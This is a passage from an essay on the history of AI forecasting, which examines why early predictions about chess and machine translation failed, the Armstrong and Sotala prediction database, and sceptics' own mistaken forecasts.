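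The forecasts of human-level AI fit the hypothesis better. If Simon and Minsky expected programs that played games and proved theorems to broaden quickly into programs that could do any job, a clearer idea of what was missing might have made them more cautious. But this is hard to establish without knowing how much weight they gave to those programs. In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, a collection of his blog posts, Brooks argues that researchers understood the difference between narrow programs and general intelligence. He says that general intelligence had always been the goal, and that they used toy worlds of wooden blocks only because their tools allowed nothing better. He adds that they did not think general intelligence was close. That may be true of most of them, but it is hard to reconcile with what Simon wrote in 1965.

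Researchers in machine translation made a different mistake. According to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quotes, they had solved a large number of problems quickly and did not realize that these were the easy ones. By 1954 they had a mechanical dictionary that converted Russian words into English, and many thought a working translator would follow soon. Over the next ten years, five American government agencies spent about $20 million on the problem. In 1966 an official report concluded that useful machine translation was not in prospect.

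Choosing the right meaning of a word often requires knowing what the sentence is about. The translation researchers had therefore mistaken a task that needs broad knowledge for one that doesn't, whereas Hofstadter made the opposite mistake about chess. A better understanding of generality would probably have led the researchers to predict a later date. Even so, it is unclear whether translation requires a general faculty. Specialized translation programs became useful before general-purpose language models did, apparently because they had far more text to learn from.

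### Why chess took thirty years longer

The simplest explanation for Simon's error on chess is the number of possible moves. If a program considers *b* moves in each position and looks *d* moves ahead, it has to examine about

*b* × *b* × … × *b* = *b*ᵈ

positions. With five moves to consider each time, looking six moves ahead means examining 15,625 positions, and looking twelve ahead means examining about 244 million. Each extra move of foresight multiplies the work by five. The mathematician James Lighthill gave this "combinatorial explosion" as a main reason for the field's disappointments in a critical report to Britain's Science Research Council in 1973.

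The benefit of faster computers grows only slowly with their speed. In their part of the 1997 article with Seirawan, Simon and Toshinori Munakata estimated that Deep Blue effectively considered four or five moves per position. Its speed doubled between the two matches against Kasparov. By the formula above, doubling the speed adds log 2 / log 5, or about 0.43 of a move, if *b* is five, and half a move if *b* is four.

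Grace (2015) reports in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* that chess programs gain about 30 to 60 rating points each time computing power doubles, which lets us estimate how much of the delay was due to hardware. Dreyfus described the best program of 1972 as at most a "class C amateur", a rating of about 1,500, and Kasparov's rating was about 2,800. If computing power doubled every 18 months, it doubled about 17 times in the 25 years after 1972, which would account for between 500 and 1,000 of the 1,300 points. Better methods, special-purpose chips and more chess knowledge would have had to supply the rest.

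This arithmetic is rough, but it suggests that Simon had little chance of being right. On the same assumptions, hardware would have added only 200 to 400 points between 1957 and 1967, at a time when the programs played worse than most beginners. He needed a large improvement in method, which he expected to come from selectivity. In 1996 he told The New York Times, whose report The Spokesman-Review reprinted, that he had not understood that brute force would be what brought computers level with people.

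In an article a year later, he and Munakata credited most of Deep Blue's recent improvement to chess knowledge, including a large library of openings, better evaluation of positions, and the ability to value a piece differently in different kinds of position. This is compatible with his earlier statement about brute force. Brute force could have brought computers close to Kasparov, and knowledge could have made the difference between losing to him in 1996 and beating him in 1997. The improvement did not come from a general faculty in either account.

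John McCarthy, who coined the phrase "artificial intelligence", was disappointed by how machines had won at chess. In a 1997 article, reproduced on the website of the programming language SWI-Prolog, he wrote that they needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player does. Researchers had once compared chess to the fruit fly, which geneticists study because it is simple. McCarthy thought computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing. The programs had become very good at chess, but researchers had learned little about thought from them, which broadly explains why chess was such a poor guide to general AI.

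Some people rejected Simon's forecast at the time because they knew about chess, not because they had a theory of intelligence. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes an acquaintance who had read about the program on which Simon based the forecast. He says he laughed because he "knew too much about chess".

### Knowledge, perception and promises

Besides a missing generalization faculty, the obvious explanations for failed predictions of general AI are too little computing power, too little everyday knowledge, and the difficulty of seeing and moving. McCarthy's proposal for the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name conceded that computers might be too slow and have too little memory, but called programmers' inability to make full use of them the major obstacle. According to Brooks, no computer of the time had more than a few tens of kilobytes of memory. Some early methods,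 including neural networks, were probably better than they looked on such machines.

Computers also lacked everyday knowledge. Dreyfus thought they had trouble with context because, unlike people, they don't live in the world and so can't ignore countless irrelevant facts without first considering them. It is hard to tell whether this trouble came from a shortage of knowledge or a missing faculty. Someone who knows a great deal about kitchens will see at once what matters in one, and she may not need a separate ability to notice relevance. Language models are some evidence for the simpler explanation, a shortage of knowledge, since they have read a huge amount of text and handle context much better than anything that existed in 1972.

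The difficulty of automating perception and movement surprised researchers because people find both easy. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that such tasks are often harder for machines than chess or algebra. According to Brooks, a computer vision researcher in the early 1960s had to take a photograph, print it, fix the print to a rotating drum and scan it with a single light sensor. Games and logic needed only a keyboard and a printer, so researchers worked on those instead.

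This choice could have produced optimistic forecasts even if researchers made no mistake about how chess relates to general ability. They started with the tasks that suited their equipment, made quick progress, and may have assumed that other tasks would go about as well. Bar-Hillel similarly complained that the first problems solved in translation were the easiest ones. On the many-tools view, neglecting the other tasks would also leave programs without generality, because each task would require tools that nobody had started to build. The choice of tasks is therefore an alternative explanation to a single missing faculty, but it is compatible with the looser claim that early programs were narrow.

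Forecasters also had bad information about what programs could already do. In 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a meeting of philosophers that chess machines could answer a master's moves with the correct textbook replies until some way into the middle game. Dreyfus reports that in October 1960 the program written by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Eight years later Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, wrote that machines could play at championship level. Dreyfus admits to writing polemically, and he chose the worst examples. Still, anyone who believed claims like Wiener's and Michie's would have expected a machine champion too soon, whatever they thought about generality.

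Optimism can also come from who makes predictions and which ones get published. People who expect AI to arrive soon are more likely to work on it, and magazines are more likely to print a forecast of ten years than one of a hundred. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guesses that the first effect moves the median forecast earlier by around two decades and the second by less than a decade. Together, if these guesses are right, they would produce an error nearly as large as Simon's on chess.

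A survey that Michie carried out in the 1970s suggests that the selection was strong. It covered many more computer scientists than the handful of people known to have made public predictions before 1980, and most respondents seem not to have expected human-level AI by 2014. The famous forecasts were too early, but most of the field may never have believed them, so it is doubtful that forecasters in this period were too optimistic in general.

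### A database of predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. The dates often differed by fifty years or more, so many of them must be wrong.

About a third of the predictions (34 of 95) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away. A forecaster who chooses such a date can say her work will soon matter, and she will probably have retired before anyone can prove her wrong. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of the forecaster's expected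 death.

The best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this finding came from a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. They thought one column separated 62 experts from 33 non-experts, but it recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Ray Kurzweil, Moravec and Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by who had made them.

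| Forecasters | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The most optimistic forecasters were the researchers working on general AI. They presumably thought about the difference between narrow and general AI more than anyone else in the table, so if overlooking that difference caused optimism, they should have been among the least optimistic. The comparison doesn't support the hypothesis, but it isn't decisive, because the groups are small and people who think general AI is near are more likely to choose to work on it.

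Only 15 of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012. Armstrong and Sotala thought the failed ones looked much like the rest, with the same preference for dates about twenty years away, and suspected that recent forecasters were making the same mistakes. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) later concluded in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement.

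Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish work that mostly takes time and money from work that takes a new idea. Managers can estimate the first kind fairly well, but nobody knows how to predict when a mathematician will prove a famous conjecture. If general AI depends on a faculty that nobody knows how to build, its arrival is just as hard to predict. A believer in the hypothesis should therefore be less certain about the date, and not simply expect a later one, because somebody might discover the missing idea next year.

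### Predictions that machines would fail

Sceptics have made the opposite error. In 1972 Dreyfus wrote that the best chess program, MacHack, seemed to have reached a point of saturation, as one would expect given the limitations of digital computers. He was right that Simon's date had passed and that the claims had been exaggerated. But he also believed that good players depend on a human way of seeing what matters on the board, and he concluded that computers would stop improving without it. Like Hofstadter, he assumed that a machine must need the same ability people use to play chess.

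McDermott told his students in 1996 that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best chess players, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov the following year. He doesn't say he based his prediction on computers lacking a general faculty, so his error may only show that progress is hard to date, even a year ahead. Grace points out that chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating the champion. Programs that improve steadily can seem far from a milestone until shortly before they reach it.

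Later sceptics made claims about all four of Simon's predictions, or about problems that had no known answer. *What AI Still Can't Do*, the abstract of a 2021 talk, says that only the chess prediction had come true and that the others were not close. The 1996 proof from Argonne contradicts this for theorems, unless the theorem had to be important. Since the talk, OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. The abstract still looks right about psychology.

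Roitblat predicted in 2025 that current models would be unable to solve "insight problems" with no known answer. An insight problem becomes easy only when the solver looks at it in a new way. Suppose someone cuts two opposite corners off a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the remaining 62. Trying arrangements could take a very long time. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes can't cover it because each one covers a square of each colour.

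If OpenAI's account of its model is accurate, Roitblat's prediction has probably failed. He could answer that the problems the model solved required a lot of search but no insight. That may be true of some of them, but he can't conclude it just because a machine solved them, since he himself argues that nobody can infer a method from a success.

Not every low forecast of AI progress depends on the belief that AI lacks a generalization faculty. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected AI to score 14 per cent on a hard coding benchmark in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one set of the benchmark's problems, though that set may be easier than the whole. Most of these experts probably had no settled view about a generalization faculty, and may have expected slower progress because earlier progress had been slower.

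When a sceptic says that a task needs a faculty machines lack and a machine then does the task, there are two possible explanations. The task may never have needed the faculty, as with chess, or the machine may have acquired some of it. Deep Blue's designers knew how it worked, so the first explanation clearly applies to it. It is much harder to tell which applies to a language model that proves theorems, translates and learns unfamiliar games. The sceptic's forecast was wrong either way, but only the first explanation suggests that she was wrong about what people have and software lacks.

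### Disagreement about dates

Experts still disagree widely about when human-level AI will arrive. In 2008 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted that machines would pass that level in the mid-2020s. In 2019 Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, estimated that superintelligent AI was about eighty years away, and said that most AI researchers expected it sooner. Mitchell quotes both predictions. Brooks, writing in 2018, thought that the field was not at a sudden turning point, since thousands of researchers had already worked on general intelligence for 62 years. Models became much more general soon afterwards, so he seems to have been wrong to judge the next few years by the field's long history.

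Roitblat cites an estimate that AI had 88 per cent of the capabilities needed for general AI by 2025, but he thinks general AI depends on inventions that nobody has made yet and that are very hard to predict. Yann LeCun said in February 2026 that it was still years away. Legg's date has now arrived, and whether he was right depends on how general AI is defined. ARC Prize does not count GPT-6 Astra as general AI, even though it learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people when using its maker's memory features.

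Some of the disagreement has always been about what people are predicting. AI Impacts describes how two researchers answered the same question about AI that is roughly as good as humans. Pei Wang took this to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, whatever it could do. Nils Nilsson proposed asking instead when machines would be able to perform around 80 per cent of human jobs. People who believe in a generalization faculty will tend to use Wang's criterion, and people who think ability comes from many tools will tend to use Nilsson's. They could agree about everything machines will do over the next twenty years and still give different dates for general AI.
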